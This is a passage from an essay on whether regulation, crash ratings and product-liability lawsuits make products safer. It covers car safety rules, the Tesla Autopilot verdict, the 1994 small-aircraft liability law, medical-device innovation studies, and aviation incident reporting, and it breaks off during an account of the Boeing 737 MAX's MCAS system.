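Car insurers could not do what the Hartford company had done with boilers. They sell to owners, not makers, and the car is already built when an owner asks for cover. A discount might persuade some buyers to choose a safer model, but no insurer could refuse to cover cars without airbags while its competitors kept covering them. Because insurers paid for injuries across the whole fleet, they still had a strong interest in rules that applied to all cars.

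In the 1970s NHTSA decided to require crash protection that worked without any action by the occupant. Carmakers could install airbags or belts that closed automatically, and they planned to use mainly the belts, many of which owners could detach. In 1981 the agency, under a new administration, cancelled the requirement, saying that detachable belts might save few lives. State Farm and other insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had acted arbitrarily, partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone.

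NHTSA restored the rule in 1984 but promised to drop it if states covering two-thirds of the population required people to wear seat belts. That gave car makers a reason to lobby for seat-belt laws, and many states passed them. Too few of the laws qualified, so the rule stayed, and in 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars and light trucks by the end of the decade. Kahane estimates that frontal airbags had saved about 43,000 lives by 2012. But an inflating airbag could also injure or kill a child in the front seat. Makers redesigned the bags in 1998 and 1999, and later versions could switch themselves off or inflate more gently.

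Belt laws probably saved more lives than airbags did. Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technology saved 4,835 lives in 1984 and more than 11,000 in 1988. This was the largest increase in the record, and it happened because laws aimed at drivers got people to fasten belts that had been in their cars for years.

### Did the rules save lives?

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, published the most influential attack on the car safety rules in 1975. Engineering studies had implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without the required devices. Peltzman argued that these studies ignored how drivers respond. If a belt and a padded panel make a crash less dangerous, a driver can go a little faster, or take a little less care, at the same risk of dying as before. Drivers then take some of the benefit as quicker journeys, and pedestrians face more danger because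 the devices don't protect them. Insurance creates moral hazard in much the same way.

To test this, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to death rates from before the Act, using factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers. He then used it to predict death rates after 1965 without regulation. Deaths per mile had been falling for decades, and the actual figures up to 1972 were close to the prediction. Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset the benefits almost completely. The yearly data suggested that fewer people were dying inside cars and more outside them.

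Kahane's estimate of 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012 comes from a different kind of calculation, so it is not the refutation it appears to be. If 1,000 unbelted drivers died in frontal collisions with other vehicles in cars of 1960 design, collapsible steering columns would cut those deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts would cut the remainder by 42%, to 510, and airbags would cut that by 25.3%, to 381. Kahane worked in the opposite direction, starting with the people who actually died each year, removing their vehicles' safety features one at a time, newest first, and calculating how many more would have died at each step.

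The effectiveness figures come from real crashes, and many have held up well in follow-up studies. But the method assumes, as Kahane acknowledges, that people would have driven the same way and the same distance in less safe cars, so it cannot detect the behaviour Peltzman described. If belted drivers took more risks and crashed more often, comparing drivers with their passengers would not show it, because both were in the same crash.

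Kahane's yearly figures do weaken Peltzman's case in another way. By his estimates, 40,103 vehicle occupants died in 1972, and 42,281 would have died without the new equipment, a difference of about 5%. Most cars were still old, and few people wore belts. So Peltzman was looking for a 20% effect when the equipment had probably delivered about a quarter of that. The gap he attributed to drivers may have come mostly from an overoptimistic forecast. A 5% effect would also have been hard to detect in those years, when a huge generation of teenagers started to drive and new interstate highways opened.

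Later studies only partly supported Peltzman. Robert Crandall and John Graham (1984) found some offsetting behaviour, but far too little to cancel the benefits. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) used the different dates at which states passed seat-belt laws and found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by less than NHTSA had claimed. They found no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered others.

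Kahane's total of 613,501 lives saved includes those saved by features that makers fitted before a rule required them, or that no rule ever required, so regulation can't be credited with all of them. Seat belts account for 329,715 and depended on people wearing them. Equipment that works without any action by the occupants, such as steering columns, door locks, side beams and stability control, accounts for 231,039, and airbags for another 42,856.

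Over the same period, occupant deaths per mile fell by 81%. Kahane estimates that safer vehicles and greater belt use alone would have cut the risk to 44% of its 1960 level, and that everything else, including roads, medicine, drink-driving laws and an ageing population, would alone have cut it to 43%. Multiplied together, these leave 19%. Peltzman was right that much of the decline had nothing to do with the rules for cars, but safer vehicles and greater belt use contributed about as much as all the other causes combined.

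Babcock credits engineers instead, arguing that the improvement came from invention and happened worldwide. But the collapsible steering column, which accounts for about 80,000 of the lives saved in Kahane's total, existed by 1967, and the lap belt is older. The international comparison does count against lawsuits as the cause, since by Babcock's own account no other country had copied American product liability. It is little help in judging regulation, because every leading car-making country had regulation.

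### Crash ratings, and the side nobody tested

A rule sets a minimum, but buyers can't tell a car that barely passes from one that passes easily. Crash ratings show them the difference. NHTSA has published crash-test results for new cars since 1979. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, began its own crash ratings in the 1990s.

Ratings can also work faster than regulation. Research in the 1990s showed that head restraints protected people better if they were taller and closer to the head. The insurers' institute began rating them on both measures in 1995. NHTSA changed its rule in December 2004 and phased in the change for front seats over the 2010 and 2011 model years, according to Kahane.

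In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced a harder crash test. A car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a barrier with only the outer 25% of its front, as if it had clipped a tree or a pole. The barrier misses the main structure that absorbs a frontal crash, and many cars that did well in older tests did badly in this one. Of 13 small SUVs in an early round, 11 received one of the two lowest ratings. No law required carmakers to respond, but IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that within about four years 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 models. Nearly three-quarters of those models then earned the top rating.

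The institute ran the test on the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver and many have no passenger. In 2016 its engineers took seven small SUVs with the top rating on that side and crashed them on the other:

| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side | Did the two sides look the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good | Yes |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable | Yes |
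| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable | Yes |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable | Yes |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal | No |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal | Yes |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor | No |

The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door came open. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front* rating page for the RAV4, Toyota had reinforced the structure on the driver's side after the 2013 redesign but not on the passenger's side. The Rogue's door hinge pillar tore off. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical but also gave way much more on the passenger's side, probably because the makers used stronger or slightly thicker metal only on the driver's side.

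This is designing to the test, which means improving what a test measures while leaving the same weakness in parts the test doesn't cover. The makers had an excuse, because IIHS had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that let them fix more models quickly. The differences for the Tucson and the CR-V were also small enough to be chance. But when IIHS crashed the RAV4 and the CR-V on the passenger's side in its older, less severe test, which uses 40% of the car's width, both did about as well as on the driver's side. Countries that drive on the left run similar tests on the right-hand side, so a model designed for the world market has to be strong on both. The RAV4's two sides did differ in the 25% test, but only IIHS ran that test, and it had previously run it only on the driver's side.

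The flaw mattered because more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014. The institute responded by rating the passenger's side as well. That closes the gap, but it requires a tester who looks for weaknesses after carmakers have learned the test and who can afford to keep crashing cars.

### People outside the car

Steering columns, belts, airbags and crash ratings all protect people inside the car, who chose it or at least chose to get into it, while pedestrians have no say in which car hits them. Only about 2,900 of the 613,501 lives saved in Kahane's estimate belonged to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Better brakes and stability control saved them by helping drivers avoid hitting people, but none of these technologies makes a car less harmful to somebody it does hit.

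US pedestrian deaths rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022, before easing slightly. Drivers' phones, faster roads and poor lighting may have contributed, and so may the shift from sedans to SUVs and pickups, which often have taller, blunter fronts. Such a front strikes an adult in the chest instead of the legs and tends to knock the person down instead of onto the hood. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2023 that vehicles with hoods more than 40 inches high were about 45% more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than low vehicles with sloping fronts. The economist Justin Tyndall (2024) estimated that an extra 10 centimetres of front-end height raises the risk of death by about 22%.

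Safer designs were available. The European Union adopted pedestrian protection rules in 2003, and carmakers met them with softer hoods and more space between the hood and the engine. NHTSA did not propose a comparable American standard until September 2024. Its proposal would test how hard a hood strikes a pedestrian's head but would not limit the hood's height. Without a rule, buyers have little reason to demand hoods that are safer for pedestrians. Some like a tall hood because it feels safer to drive, so sales may even encourage designs that are more dangerous to pedestrians.

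A bystander hit by a car can sue its maker, and one such lawsuit, against Tesla, is an important recent test of liability for car design. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

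In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Insurance Journal (2026) puts the damages at $42.6 million compensatory and $200 million punitive. It was the first federal jury verdict on such a crash, because Tesla had settled earlier cases or persuaded courts to dismiss them. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the plaintiffs hired a forensic expert to recover crash data that Tesla had said it did not have. Tesla called its denial an honest mistake.

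The plaintiffs said that the car lacked a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with insurers' and technology companies' associations in support of Tesla's appeal, replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. McGee had a foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system. The Chamber and its allies warn that makers will add fewer safety features if adding one makes them liable for leaving out others.

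That might happen with a feature whose only purpose is safety, but Autopilot was also a selling point. *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, a note from Marquette University Law School, describes a 2016 promotional video with a statement that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. A company that encourages drivers to trust the car has more reason than others to check that they are still watching the road. And if industry custom determined liability, a whole industry could avoid it by leaving out the same feature, much as boilermakers did with the butt joint.

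Tesla began using the cabin camera to monitor drivers in 2021, and in December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, it recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. The regulator therefore secured a change across the fleet well before the jury's verdict, whereas Ford recalled the older Pintos a few months after the Grimshaw verdict. The threat of a verdict may still have played some part in Tesla's changes, because the Florida crash came before both of them and the lawsuit came before the recall.

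The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla took the case to the federal appeals court in Atlanta. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Florida's attorney general has sided with the company. Electrek reports that a state bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems died in committee in March, but its sponsor can bring it back next session.

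## Small aircraft: what followed when older planes were exempted from lawsuits

Lawsuits over car design and federal safety rules arrived together, so it is hard to tell what the lawsuits achieved. Small aircraft offer a cleaner test. In August 1994 Congress removed most of manufacturers' liability for planes more than 18 years old but kept it for younger ones, so two planes of the same model could come under different law because of their age.

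These planes belong to general aviation, which means all civil flying except commercial airlines. Most have a single propeller engine, and the pilot is often the owner.

### The slump and the lawsuits

US manufacturers shipped about 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 but only 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. During the 1960s and 1970s, courts across the country adopted strict liability for defective products. The industry's annual bill for claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986.

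Some firms could not afford costs like these. Sontag (1994), in *Indirect Effects of Product Liability on a Corporation*, writes that Piper paid a $30 million premium in 1987, on sales of $75 million, for a policy that did not cover the first $25 million of losses. Piper went bankrupt in 1991. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, but seven years later it was still spending $20 million a year on product liability and fighting about 200 lawsuits over planes it had already sold. Sontag's own company, which made aircraft ignition systems, had faced more than 35 major claims, so this account comes from someone with a stake in the issue.

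Lawsuits, which the manufacturers blamed for the slump, don't explain its timing well. *Planes, claims and automobiles* (Works in Progress, 2022) points out that shipments fell sharply from 1980, while liability insurance was still getting cheaper. Sales of boats and motor homes collapsed at about the same time. *Rhetoric and Reality* (Tarry and Truitt, 1995) argues that the industry had built too many planes in the late 1970s. Veterans were rushing to take flying lessons before an expected cut in their subsidy, and dealers were buying planes to resell at inflated prices. Then fuel prices soared, interest rates reached 19% and the economy went into recession. Buyers who still wanted a plane could choose from thousands of nearly new ones.

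Tarry and Truitt also criticize the industry's most quoted statistic, that liability cost $70,000 to $100,000 for every plane built in 1987. Suppose a firm pays $20 million for insurance in a year when it builds 200 planes. That is $100,000 per new plane, but if the policy also covers 100,000 older planes still flying, the cost per plane at risk is about $200. When production falls, the cost per new plane rises even if nobody files another lawsuit.

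A firm remains liable for its old planes even if it stops building new ones, as Cessna discovered. But paying for that liability can still use up the money for new models and deter investors. A French company dropped its plan to buy Piper in 1991 because it could not get enough protection from liability for planes Piper had already built. The lawsuits probably did not start the slump, but they made it deeper and longer.

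### The 1994 Act

The U.S. *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* barred lawsuits against manufacturers over accidents that happened more than 18 years after a plane's first delivery. It applied to aircraft certified for fewer than 20 passengers and not flying a scheduled service. A new 18-year period began for each replacement part.

The Act had four exceptions. People could still sue if the manufacturer had knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, or hidden relevant safety information from it. Patients on medical flights, people who were not aboard, and anyone with a claim under a written warranty could also sue. The Act therefore mostly removed the right to sue from people who had chosen to fly in an old plane. Pilots' associations lobbied hard for it, even though their own members would lose that right, because they wanted manufacturers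 to return to the market.

One large manufacturer told GAO that its open lawsuits had fallen from about 900 in the early 1980s to about 80. Cessna resumed making piston-engine planes in 1996, and industry shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000, though that was still less than a sixth of the 1978 level. The economy was booming and companies had begun to buy shares in business jets, so the Act doesn't explain all of the growth. Some of the liability moved elsewhere, especially to maintenance firms, according to *Looking Back*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association.

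### What owners did when they could no longer sue

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the Act to study whether the right to sue makes owners less careful. If an accident does harm *h* and the manufacturer will pay a share *s* of it, the owner bears only (1 − *s*)*h*. Suppose a $300 inspection cuts the chance of a $500,000 accident by one in a thousand. The inspection is worth doing because it prevents $500 of expected harm. But if the owner expects to recover 60% of any loss from the manufacturer, it saves the owner only $200, and a calculating owner will skip it. The Act cut *s* to zero for old planes, so the same inspection would save their owners the full $500.

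Normally, reducing manufacturers' liability may lead them to take less care while owners take more. Helland and Tabarrok could isolate the effect on owners because manufacturers had designed these planes long before the law changed.

They started from the federal aircraft registry for 1982 to 2003, which covers more than 210,000 planes, and matched it to official accident records. Accidents are rare, so they drew 10,000 planes that had had at least one and 10,000 that had had none, then reweighted the results to match the whole fleet. Their main comparison was between planes over and under 18, before and after the Act. It allowed for the model, the year of manufacture, the calendar year and the gradual effect of age. They then checked the result in other ways:

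| Comparison | Estimated change in the yearly chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| Planes over 18 against younger ones, before and after the Act | 11.2% lower |
| Planes passing 18 in the years after the Act | 11.6% lower |
| Only planes aged 17 and 19, before and after the Act | About 15% lower, but not statistically significant |
| A pretend law in 1987 | Slightly higher, and not statistically significant |

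About 0.74% of planes had an accident in a typical year, so the main estimate is a fall of less than a tenth of a percentage point. The estimate depends somewhat on how risk is assumed to change with age. Assuming a straight line gives a relative fall of 19%, while more flexible curves give 10% to 12%. The fall was 13.6% in the journal version (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012), according to Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013).

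Owners also seem to have changed how they flew. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by 67% from a low base. These figures come from a survey with only two years of data after the Act. Evidence on other precautions comes from accident reports, which overrepresent careless pilots. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked separately at accidents that investigators blamed on weather alone, since these could happen to almost anyone. In that group, pilots of exempt planes were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans, and 14.5% more likely to have had the plane inspected within a year.

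All this fits moral hazard, but it seems unlikely that pilots risked their lives because their heirs could sue Cessna, and the study's breakdown of accidents by severity suggests they did not. Major accidents did not fall. The whole decline came from minor ones, which were only 12% of the total and would have had to disappear almost completely to account for it. Helland and Tabarrok don't put much weight on the breakdown because the numbers are small. If it is roughly right, though, the Act prevented minor damage more than deaths, and their estimate of 58 fewer deaths a year is too high. More careful maintenance may also explain part of the change. Once injured people could not sue the manufacturer of an old plane, they had more reason to sue the mechanic, who then had more reason to inspect it carefully.

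### What the Act could not show about design

The study holds design constant to isolate owners' behaviour, so it measures how carefully people use planes and can't show whether liability makes manufacturers design safer ones. A 1970 Cessna was already built by 1994, so it would have flown the same even if its manufacturer had stopped caring about safety that year.

The Act also left in place most of the incentive to design new planes safely. If a plane flies for 40 years with the same expected liability cost each year, and its manufacturer discounts future costs at 7% a year, the first 18 years account for about three-quarters of the discounted total. The Act therefore removed about a quarter of that cost for a new plane, and all the remaining liability cost for a plane built in 1970.

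The V-tail Bonanza is better evidence on design. Beech introduced the plane in 1947 with two slanted tail surfaces instead of the usual three. In the early 1950s it enlarged the surfaces without moving the internal beam that held them up, so the front part of each had little support. About 250 of the planes broke up in the air, killing more than 500 people. A version with an ordinary tail broke up less than a twentieth as often.

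Government investigators recommended redesigning Beech's V-tail in the 1950s. In 1958 an internal Beech study found that an ordinary tail would add $1,047 to each plane's cost and noted the V-tail's advertising value. Beech blamed pilots for flying too fast and won every lawsuit until 1985, when an Alabama jury found the tail defective. It fixed the problem only after that verdict and another well-publicized crash.

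Tarry and Truitt take much of this history from an article in a trial lawyers' magazine and from testimony by an engineer critical of Beech, so they give little of the company's side. Beech was also under pressure from a US Transportation Department task force, which had reported on the tail six months before the verdict. Still, neither certification by regulators nor the plane's popularity with customers led to a fix for nearly 30 years. The plane in the Alabama case was 23 years old when it crashed. Had the 1994 Act applied, the family probably could not have sued, because the government already knew about the weak tail and Beech would have had little left to conceal.

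Nelson and Drews (2008) are more critical of liability in a second study of the market, *Strict Product Liability and Safety*. They argue that liability made new planes so expensive that sales fell by 90% and owners kept flying old ones. They estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% over 1981–2000. High prices also led buyers to choose homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

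Nelson and Drews agree with Helland and Tabarrok that liability made flying more dangerous, but they measure a different effect. Helland and Tabarrok compare planes after controlling for age, while Nelson and Drews attribute the added danger entirely to the ageing of the fleet. Their estimate also assumes that lawsuits caused the collapse in sales. If fuel prices, recession and the glut of used planes caused half of it, liability caused only part of the ageing. The accident rate fell from about 10 to about 7 per 100,000 flying hours between 1982 and 1998, so they must mean that it would have fallen further without liability.

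### Are markets and regulators enough?

Polinsky and Shavell use small aircraft as one example in a much broader case against product liability. They argue that firms already lose customers when their products hurt people, and that regulators already set standards for many products. Lawsuits should therefore be credited only with the extra safety they add, which they think is small for widely sold products. Lawsuits are also costly, because for every dollar that victims receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses.

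They concede that liability is more likely to be worthwhile for products that few people buy, because buyers and regulators give those products less attention. They also concede that the case for liability is stronger when a firm injures strangers instead of its own customers.

Goldberg and Zipursky replied that studies of a handful of products cannot support such a sweeping conclusion. They also objected to judging product liability only by the accidents it prevents and the money it transfers. They argued that it also gives people the right to hold a company to account for wrongfully injuring them, and that a regulator's fine or an insurance payout does not replace that right.

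The first objection is strong. Polinsky and Shavell rely on studies that found no measurable improvement in safety, but a fix to a single model would barely show in accident totals. Aviation should also be a favourable case for their argument, because it is heavily regulated and buyers can get plenty of safety information. Helland and Tabarrok give these same reasons for not applying their own results to other products. Yet the Bonanza's tail stayed weak for decades under these conditions. Lawsuits can also uncover evidence that customers and regulators don't have. In a case over a fatal crash in Ireland, a federal judge found that Piper had destroyed and altered incriminating documents, and refused to let the company defend itself on the merits.

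The second objection is about what the law is for, and no accident statistics could settle it.

### Does liability encourage safer inventions?

Some researchers measure how much effort firms put into design instead of measuring accident rates. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, 1993) compared large US manufacturers in the 1980s. Firms with higher liability costs generally spent more on research. At the average level of liability, the effect was about a 15% increase in research spending relative to sales. At very high levels, liability reduced innovation. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were worried about lawsuits over design. But the study compared different firms at one time, and a firm with new and risky products may have both large research budgets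 and large insurance bills.

Piper's premium in 1987 was 40% of its sales, which must be near the top of that range. Manufacturers did not respond to these costs by making safer planes. GAO's experts said that new models of the period offered no important advances in safety, despite their rising prices. After the Act, the manufacturers' association reported that research and development spending had grown by more than 150%.

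Galasso and Luo have since looked for more direct evidence in medicine, and found that inventors patented fewer medical devices when states limited doctors' liability, apparently because doctors who worry less about lawsuits have less reason to buy safer equipment. Their study of CT scanners after the radiation scare also suggests that pressure over safety encourages invention, though in that case the pressure came largely from alarmed customers.

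For medical implants, the risk of lawsuits rose instead of falling. Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients could collect little from Vitek, so they sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. Other suppliers feared similar lawsuits and stopped selling to implant makers of all kinds. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that patents on implants then fell by 36% relative to other medical devices. That figure excludes jaw and breast implants, where the failures had occurred. Patenting fell more among American firms than among foreign ones, which could buy from foreign suppliers. DuPont's own research did not decline, because implants were a tiny part of its business.

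The problem here was that DuPont had to pay, even though it had not designed the implants and could not make them safer, but it could easily leave the market. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implant, and patenting recovered four or five years later.

Lawsuits against the manufacturer itself have a more mixed effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Major lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. While one was active, the company was roughly 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product of the same type. Its patenting did not slow, and its applications recovered once the case ended. Devices released during and after the lawsuit were safer than earlier ones, with a smaller share of their problem reports involving death or injury.

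Lawsuits tend to involve devices that already have problems, and those problems could explain the drop in new products. Galasso and Luo therefore used differences in the risk of being sued that had causes other than the devices' problems. For about 100 types of device, regulators had kept many injury reports out of the public database, which affected whether anyone sued. A 2008 Supreme Court ruling also shielded devices that had passed the strictest federal review. Both checks confirmed the slowdown.

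These studies suggest that liability raises safety innovation when the cost is moderate and falls on a firm that can improve the design. It lowers innovation when the cost threatens the firm's survival or falls on a supplier that can leave the market. During a lawsuit, it can delay new products but make the eventual ones safer. Viscusi later concluded in the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that liability sometimes encourages safety measures but is especially hard on new products with uncertain risks.

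One reason manufacturers delay safer models is that a new model can look like an admission that the old one was defective, so lawyers advise device makers to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit. AOPA says established aircraft manufacturers similarly worried that a new safety feature would invite lawsuits over thousands of older planes without it.

Cirrus, a newcomer, had much less to fear from lawsuits over older planes because it had very few in service. In 1999 it began delivering a small aircraft with a parachute that could lower the whole plane to the ground. One of its founders had survived a mid-air collision, so liability was not the only motive. But the 1994 Act gave the new planes no protection from lawsuits for their first 18 years, and Cirrus fitted the parachute even though it could be sued over them.

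## Airliners: shared incident reports and the Boeing 737 MAX

Cirrus sold its parachute to people who would fly the plane themselves. Airline passengers can't choose safety features, and few know which model they are about to board. Yet airliners have become far safer than small aircraft, and writers on technology policy often cite them as proof that an industry can make a dangerous machine safe. The usual explanation is that nobody can hide an airliner crash and that it kills the airline's own customers. A crash may also put people off flying altogether, which gives every airline a reason to care about its competitors' safety.

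Flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated that the worldwide risk of dying on an airline flight was 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–77 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The second period includes both crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the main case in this section. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins puts total deaths in civil aviation since it began at about 185,000, and the recent risk on US airlines at almost zero. Even so, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people.

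Better engineering explains part of this. Jets replaced riskier propeller planes, and air traffic control improved. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 US airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that accidents per flight fell by about 7% a year after allowing for differences between the airlines. Over the period, this compounds to a fall of nearly 90%. Because the decline was common to all the airlines, it can't show how much came from technology, regulation or fear of losing customers.

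### What a crash costs an airline

If passengers punish dangerous airlines, bookings should fall after a crash. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared demand for an airline's flights after an accident with the demand expected without one. They found little or no drop in demand before 1978, when the US government stopped controlling fares and routes, and only weak signs of a drop afterwards.

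Lost bookings matter because they are one of the few losses from a crash that an airline can't insure against. Insurers pay most of the direct costs. Shareholders lost only about $4.5 million per accident on average. If a crash killed 100 people and we valued each life at just $1 million, shareholders would lose less than a twentieth of the value of the lives. *Market forces and airline safety*, by Scheraga and Ornstein, reports larger swings in share prices but attributes them to short-term trading and concludes that they give airlines no direct motive to be safer.

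The economist Ian Savage argues that airlines rarely compete on safety. In theory, he says, they should offer different levels of it, as they do with seats and meals, but market failures prevent this. If an airline did advertise better safety, passengers could hardly check the claim, because crashes are so rare.

Rose asked whether an airline's profits affect its safety. An airline short of money might put off maintenance or cut training, and one close to bankruptcy has less to lose from a crash. In Rose's model, the accident rate depends on the previous year's profit margin and on other factors such as flight length and the airline's experience. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference between airlines, was associated with about 7% fewer accidents (3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42).

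The link between profit and safety was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, which largely rules out the explanation that good managers are simply good at both. In this comparison, the same rise in margin cut accidents by about 19% at the smaller airlines in the study and 13% at the medium-sized ones. The figure for the largest airlines was 5%, which could easily be chance. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may have had easier access to money, or that regulators may have watched them more closely. The data showed no rise in accident risk after 1978, so competition did not obviously make flying more dangerous.

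BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports on a later study by Peter Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. He found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Accidents were more likely when an airline was close to its profit target, perhaps because a small saving could then determine whether it met the target.

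On this evidence, passengers and investors put surprisingly little pressure on airlines. None of these studies measures how safely manufacturers design aircraft, but they make it unlikely that customers' reactions to crashes explain most of the improvement.

### Learning from near misses

Airlines and regulators also built institutions for learning from failure. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes independently of the FAA, so it can criticize the regulator as freely as it criticizes an airline. It can't punish anyone or order changes. The law also keeps its conclusions about the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight the investigation.

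A close call can often reveal a hazard before it causes a crash. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The pilots had misunderstood the controller's clearance and descended too early. Slides from NASA (2021) describe how a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a clearance in the same way six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

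The FAA responded to the crash by tightening the rule on when pilots may descend after a controller clears them for an approach, and by requiring airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are getting too close to the ground. Either change, the first to procedure and the second to design, might have come in time for Flight 514 if the United crew's report had been shared more widely.

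The FAA tried to run a reporting system itself, but few pilots wanted to confess to the agency that punished them for breaking the rules. So it asked NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, to act as what NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* calls a disinterested intermediary. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. According to AOPA, FAA deputy administrator James Dow fought a bureaucratic battle to make the promise of immunity strong enough that people would report incidents.

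Pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff can all report anything they think put safety at risk. The FAA gives limited immunity from its own penalties to those who report within ten days. NASA is not allowed to tell the FAA who filed a report, and the FAA is not allowed to ask. Plane & Pilot's *The NASA Report* explains that the immunity covers only unintentional violations.

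A firm that expects a lawsuit has a reason to keep quiet about a hazard, as Piper did when it destroyed documents. NASA's system instead encourages reporting, because the government gives up the chance to punish a mistake in return for hearing about it.

NASA received 1,464 reports in the system's first quarter and sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards, 108 of which drew a response from the FAA or others. By May 2017 it had received more than 1.3 million reports, according to NASA (2017). These numbers show that people trust the system, but they don't measure how many accidents it has prevented. A response to a bulletin may promise a repair or explain why none is necessary.

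Airlines also now train crews to speak up and to listen to each other, because some planes had crashed when a junior officer noticed a problem but hesitated to contradict the captain. The training is called crew resource management. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) notes that flight crews must take it at various stages of their careers, and recommends something similar for teams that build AI. This professional norm is backed by a rule, but it applies to flight crews and not to the manufacturers who design and build the aircraft.

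### New engines on an old plane

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing plane with new engines, and promised it would burn up to 15% less fuel. Boeing's competing plane, the 737, dated from 1967. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes what happened next. Democratic staff wrote the report, and it is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA, but it draws on about 600,000 pages of records and on interviews with the people responsible.

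Boeing at first planned an entirely new plane. In January 2011 the head of its airliner division told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737. That spring, American Airlines warned Boeing that it was about to buy hundreds of planes from Airbus. Within months, Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 after all. One analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new plane, and the updated 737 would be ready sooner.

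The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wing. As a result, the plane's nose tended to rise too far in some conditions, which can make a wing lose lift and stall. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If MCAS detected that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, it moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

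Airlines wanted the 737 MAX to fly like the previous 737. If pilots needed simulator training before flying the MAX, airlines would have to pay for it and take those pilots off their normal flights. Boeing therefore made avoiding simulator training a design objective. In December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every plane if the FAA required such training. By early 2017 Southwest had firm orders for 200 planes and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing almost $400 million.

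This goal affected the design. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding a computed airspeed reading, as on Boeing's larger 787, to check the speed sensors. Managers refused because of the cost and because the new reading might have led to simulator training. The same year, employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact".

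### One sensor

The 737 MAX had two sensors that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, one on each side of the nose. MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that sensor failed and wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. The pilots could raise it, but MCAS would then push it down again. Comparing the two sensors would have revealed a fault, and Boeing didn't need a new invention to do this because the plane already carried both.

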